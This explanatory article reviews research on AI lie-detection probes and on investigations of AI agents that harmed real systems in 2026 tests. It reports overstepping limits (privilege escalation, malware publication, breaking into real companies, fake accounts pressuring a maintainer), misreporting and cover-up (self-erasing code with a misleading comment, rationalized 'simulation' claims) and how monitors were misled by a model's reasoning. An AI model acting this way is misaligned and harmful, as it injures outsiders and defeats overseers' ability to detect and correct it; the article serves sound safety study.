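| Probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
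| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of the loss may come from where the researchers set the threshold. On the models trained to lie, the first probe in the table had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. Its scores therefore contained some information about lying, but a threshold based on ordinary chats failed to separate lies from honest answers.

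To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to keep the same secrets about gender. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method still scored near chance, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie whether models are trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained ones. Training can make probes unreliable by changing the activations they read.

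A second language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had selected responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this judge an advantage. It would have much less evidence to use if the reasoning did not mention the belief.

All four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers didn't test whether this holds for models trained to lie. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach and that the weak hope remains plausible.

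Role-play is still a problem for probes too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested on the answers failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers both followed the prompt that set up the character. Every earlier probe also failed at least one of three tests for tracking something other than truth, such as whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe passed all three tests and separated true answers from false ones best.

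Whether a probe should flag a model playing a flat-earther depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant character, because a false answer can harm users whatever the reason for it. This definition is sensible for protecting users, but if the model had adopted the flat-earther's belief, it would not be lying by the usual definition, and a probe whose output shifted to match the character would have decoded the belief correctly.

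*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detects falsified claims by tool-using agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterward. The probe can therefore be useful for detecting falsification in transcripts during an audit, but it doesn't show what Gemini believed.

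### How many alarms would be correct

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and 95 of them set off an alarm. Of the 99,900 honest answers, 999 do too. The probability that a flagged answer is deceptive is

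95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

so only about 9% of alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A rate measured per turn is also worse than it sounds for an agent that works over many turns. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of honest 20-turn runs will contain at least one.

A second check on the flagged answers would help greatly if its errors were independent of the detector's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 deceptive answers and only about 10 of the 999 honest ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two probes trained on the same examples are unlikely to make independent errors. Independent errors are more likely when a probe is paired with a behavioral test, such as rerunning the agent after changing what it would gain by lying. This is a practical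 reason to use both methods, even though neither is reliable by itself.

### A cover-up by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case in which evidence from a model's internals cast doubt on its innocent explanation for an action. During an internal coding session, an early version of the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, by inserting the code into a configuration file. It designed the code to remove itself after running. The reason given in a comment was to keep later file comparisons clean, which is plausible because programmers review changes by comparing versions of a file.

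Anthropic examined the model's activations with two tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, which researchers interpret from the text that activates each one. A verbalizer, such as the one in a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. When the model ran the cleanup commands, features related to strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was also active as the model wrote the line that triggered the code.

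An observer could see without these tools that the model had broken a rule, and the model had called the plan "sneaky" in its own text. The internals added evidence about why it removed the code. If it did so to hide what it had done, the comment was misleading, and someone who read only the comment might have accepted it.

The evidence doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive. Verbalizers can invent details, and the two tools aren't fully independent because both interpret the same model's activations. The model may also have represented avoiding detection because self-erasing code is typical of malware, not because it had that aim. In another session, features for evasion and secrecy were active while the model worked around a safety check, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate.

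Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by rerunning the session with the configuration file left out of all file comparisons but still visible to a security reviewer. A model that removed the code only to keep the comparisons clean would no longer have a reason to do so, while one that removed it to avoid detection still would. Anthropic doesn't report such a test for this case, and it didn't observe this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

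## Whether Claude Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

In a 2026 cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a secret text from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Over almost 1,900 actions, the model got onto the real internet and published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that scan new software, installed it. One system leaked login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database. The model wrote throughout the exercise that it was in a simulation.

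Anthropic's first explanation was that the model believed it was in a simulation. The company based this on those statements alone, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the explanation in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's investigators then looked for other evidence.

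The model's statements that the systems were simulated can be read in three main ways. The model may have sincerely believed them, even if biased reasoning led it to that belief. If so, it should act differently once evidence changes its mind. It may not have cared whether the systems were real. If so, evidence might change what it writes but should not change what it does. Or it may have written the statements without believing them. If so, it should be more likely to reveal what it actually believes where it expects no one to look.

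### The same evidence in and out of context

The investigators showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the run, one at a time and without the preceding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly identified the output as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only three actions, or 1% of the total. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

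The model could therefore recognize evidence that a website was real. But the comparison exaggerates its bias, because the separate instances had to answer the question and hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence before concluding that a website is real.

But the prompt can't justify ignoring the evidence indefinitely. Suppose the prompt made it reasonable to start with a 1% probability of being on the real internet, and each output was only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After 50 independent outputs, the odds would rise from 1:99 by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which gives a probability of 54%. Real outputs aren't independent, since a simulation that convincingly imitates one website can probably imitate others. That would justify giving each new sign of reality less weight,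 but not counting it as evidence of a simulation. Mythos 5 sometimes did count such signs as evidence of a simulation. When security scanners installed its software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

An internal Anthropic research model with capabilities similar to Mythos 5's showed a smaller difference in a separate incident. It deliberated for about 50,000 tokens over whether its internet was real, and during that time it classified 31% of the evidence as real. A separate instance that saw each piece in isolation classified 66% as real. This comparison is fairer because the model was considering the question both times, and it still suggests a bias.

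Training could have encouraged such a bias without rewarding dishonesty. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so guessing "simulation" would usually have been correct. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application wasn't real. That belief was true in those episodes, but the model could have continued to hold it, and to use it to justify such actions, in a setting where it was false.

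### Answers that depended on the question

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the malicious software, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software around action 1,400.

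The rate jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, a step in which a summary replaces the earlier record of a long run. A summary can't contain evidence the record lacked, so the jump suggests the model's answers depended on what else was in its context, perhaps including its own earlier arguments. After an earlier compaction, admissions had instead fallen almost to zero.

Anthropic warns that small changes in the wording of the question also influenced these percentages. In another experiment, the investigators asked a similar question shortly before the model committed to its plan, and it acknowledged a possible real-world impact only 10% of the time, though the difference in timing may also have mattered.

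When the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This is some of the best evidence for the reading that the model was insincere, because the promise of privacy gave it no new information about the internet. However, the model may speculate more in a private note, as a person might when thinking aloud. It also still denied any risk in most of its private answers.

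When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it would take that risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

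A simple calculation shows why the revision is suspicious. If an action brings a benefit B when the target is simulated and does harm H when it is real, it is worth taking only when the probability p that the target is real satisfies

(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B / (B + H)

If the harm is 50 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so a 5% probability would rule out the action and a 1% probability would permit it. Mythos 5 received no new evidence between its two answers, only a question that made the first one awkward. But a model that put little weight on harm to others could have kept the 5% estimate and continued anyway, so Mythos 5's actions alone don't reveal which probability it was using.

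### What changed its words and what changed its actions

When the investigators reran the model with edited evidence, signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. Signs that the internet was fake didn't clearly change its actions. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real software index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

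A model can say that the target *might* be real while putting the probability at only 5%, so the cues may have changed the model's wording much more than its belief. The reruns also covered only five turns, and a model might take preparatory steps in those turns and leave the harder decision for later. Still, an agent that seriously thought it might be attacking strangers should at least have checked whether its environment was real, and Mythos 5 never tested this systematically.

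In five places, the model responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. These remarks all concerned practical questions, such as whether two machines could reach the same service, and none came while the model was considering a harmful action. They show that it sometimes set aside the question of whether it was in a simulation, but not that it would knowingly harm someone.

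A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. But in 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software. An agent that didn't care whether the upload was real or simulated would have had no reason to do this.

The model's recent activity also affected whether it stopped. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last item in its context, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. In reruns without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue contributed to the biased reasoning, since a model that is already doing something may interpret new evidence in a way that lets it keep going.

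### Signs in the activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, gave some support to the idea that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts about being in a simulation. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. The investigators excluded cases where the surrounding text also raised that possibility, because the NLA could have been repeating the text.

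A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. Words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", had elevated scores at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where the model described its environment as simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched control.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak, with good reason. NLAs invent details, and the 19% figure needs a baseline, such as how often the same signal appears when the model correctly describes a simulation. "Real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real checkout page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. The investigators also didn't edit these activations to test whether they influenced the model's actions, so the model could have represented the truth without using it.

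Some NLA descriptions also suggested that the model was rationalizing. Of the 2,430 answers in which it described its actions as harmless, 103 (4%) had NLA descriptions that repeatedly used phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was arguing in those answers that it could continue, so the NLA may have accurately summarized the text without detecting a hidden motive.

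The investigators asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, and it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its plans. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalization. The investigators found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if these were the remaining 15 answers, the same rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signs about half the time, so a larger comparison group would be more informative.

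### Two other models with different mistakes

The internal research model began looking elsewhere after its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. It concluded from its tests that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and it broke into a neighboring system belonging to a real company. Near the end, it recognized the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

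The model may have stopped by chance, although this looks like a sincere believer correcting its mistake. When the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the real name with a fictional one, so the name did make a difference. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, it stopped every time, compared with 14% of the time after a neutral insertion.

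It was also willing to quit when the investigators changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When they reran it from the point where its target had shut down, it always quit within four turns. In other reruns, they gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It then left the real targets alone but always went looking for simulated ones. The main problem may have been that it kept searching for an acceptable way to continue, which gave it repeated chances to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

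Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in a third incident. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its task. It wrote that the website was real, and when the investigators asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. When they asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that its actions weren't permitted.

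Opus 4.7 changed its behavior when given evidence about authorization, but not when given further evidence that the company was real. It still acted against the site about two-thirds of the time when an added record showed that the business was years old. A notice on the site prohibiting access lowered the rate from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions read from the site without changing anything. An observer who assumed that all three models had mistaken reality for a simulation would have given Opus 4.7 the wrong correction.

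| Model | What it wrote about its targets | Evidence that had little or no effect | Change that stopped the attack in every rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Signs that the internet was real | A flat statement that the host was live, though it sometimes sought a simulated route |
| Internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognized a company | The company's name, which stopped it in 5.5% of reruns | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment was real |
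| Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | A record of the company's age | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

A correct belief about scope doesn't guarantee restraint either. During tests at OpenAI, agents broke out of their isolated environments and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to published investigations cited in *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, the agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but rarely stopped. This behavior alone doesn't establish that they knew the attack was wrong but cared more about succeeding. As the essay points out, if an agent had stopped, people could just as easily have said that it understood the boundary and chose to respect it. Both explanations need further evidence, such as an internal state that predicts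 when an agent will stop and that changes its behavior when researchers edit it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Mythos 5 also acted against real people in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately given agents internet access. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations. UK AISI wrote in its *Incident Report*, published in August, that it couldn't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

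Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The fake accounts were meant to mislead the maintainer. But whether the model was also dishonest with its evaluators depends on whether it believed its own claim that the people it targeted were "personas" in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rerunning the model from a summary of its earlier work, in an environment without internet access. They replaced words such as "persona" in the summary with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the accounts belonged to outsiders and that the plan would have consequences for real people. With each version of the summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about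 the situation.

With about four clarifications, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This gap between statements and actions is larger than the one Anthropic found, where a single line was enough to stop the model from uploading software. The position of the text may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the clarifications were scattered through a long summary. Alongside the clarifications, the summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparations as continuing, which makes their measure stricter than one that counts only completed attacks.

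The answers may also show only what the model could work out when asked, as with the grid-world agent that walked into walls. A question about harm may have led Mythos 5 to consider evidence it hadn't considered while working. In many of the attacking runs, Mythos 5 and the other models never mentioned possible harm in their reasoning.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this mismatch between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear mismatch remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Comparing an agent's behavior with its answers to several questions is therefore safer than relying on one answer that contradicts it.

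### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often defended the wrong answer with arguments that didn't support it. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant and took this as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, although many human programmers have such a file. In 34%, it reasoned that the exercise must have a reliable way in, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, although the date was correct.

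Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and it is easier to find valid arguments for a true conclusion than for a false one. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model also makes invalid arguments that the maintainer is real.

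Two other results support the researchers' interpretation more strongly. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, starting from the summary with all 16 clarifications, and as its attack progressed, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the new evidence in those 25 runs and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six, and favored a link in one.

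### Which reading fits

The effort Mythos 5 put into arguing that its targets weren't real is hard to reconcile with complete indifference. In Anthropic's simulated version of these incidents, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never wrote that both the infrastructure and the people were real and then caused severe harm. An indifferent model should have done so at least occasionally, although it might also claim out of habit that its targets weren't real, after deciding what to do.

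Insincerity would explain why the model admitted more in private, and it fits the NLA results if those are accurate. But Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model didn't try to hide its actions in the incident with the software repository. Its answers contradict each other, so they can't all be accurate reports of a stable belief, but this doesn't show that it had a stable belief to conceal. The MASK benchmark for honesty, for example, would record a model that answered this inconsistently as having no belief.

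The evidence best fits biased belief, if "belief" can include something less settled than the word usually suggests. An unambiguous correction made the model drop its original plan, so its view that it was in a simulation affected its actions. But that view became firmer as the model went on with its attack, even when new evidence pointed the other way. In that respect it resembles acceptance, the attitude of a lawyer who builds a case on a client's story. Biased belief doesn't fully explain why the model continued when it admitted that it might be wrong, so the model must also have been somewhat careless about harm.

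Researchers could test this by giving the model the same ambiguous signs of a live connection in a task that it can complete only if the internet is real. If the model simply expects simulations, it should still conclude that the connection is simulated, but if its conclusions depend on what the task requires, it should now conclude that the connection is real. Researchers could also offer Mythos 5 the penalty-free exit that the internal research model took, and check whether it interprets the evidence more accurately when it doesn't have to continue.

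### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 simulated exercises that tempted them to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did this in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in 0%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did it in 32%.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Anthropic's September investigation offers some evidence for training. The company took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further with more exercises that reward respecting boundaries, such as stopping when a task is impossible. This version averaged about 2.8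 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training.

The institute's doubt is based on what the models wrote about the tests. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested. When asked afterward, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models suspected such a test much more often, and this suspicion generally led them not to attack. Anthropic's training experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because training a model to respect boundaries might also make it better at recognizing tests of that behavior.

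A model that believes a website is simulated, as in a hacking game with fake targets, may be more willing to attack it, whereas a model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to hold back because it thinks its restraint is being judged. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The low rates of Anthropic's newer models may understate how often they would attack when they don't suspect a test.

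Researchers could separate the effects of training and awareness by suppressing a model's internal signs of being tested. They would look for a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then steer the model away from it during the exercise. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked, its restraint would probably not depend on recognizing the test. If attacks became common, awareness would be the more likely explanation for its restraint, as long as steering by the same amount in a random direction didn't have the same effect. The direction might also encode general caution or the format of a test, so researchers would need to check that the model remained careful in situations unrelated to testing. Järviniemi and colleagues measured awareness only from written reasoning and answers to questions, which would miss a suspicion the model never expressed.

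They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says its environment is simulated. Models sometimes say this in real use, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Anthropic is more cautious about results from its own simulations, because a model that correctly notices flaws in a simulation has made a reasonable inference. But the recommendation can apply even when the inference is reasonable. If a model acts recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is real, developers need to know how often it will think so in real situations.

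A model's account of its situation can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic applied one of its monitors to the record of Mythos 5's attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real. It flagged about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning wouldn't work in every case, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. A monitor that first judged the actions alone and then read the model's explanation could catch both kinds of attack.
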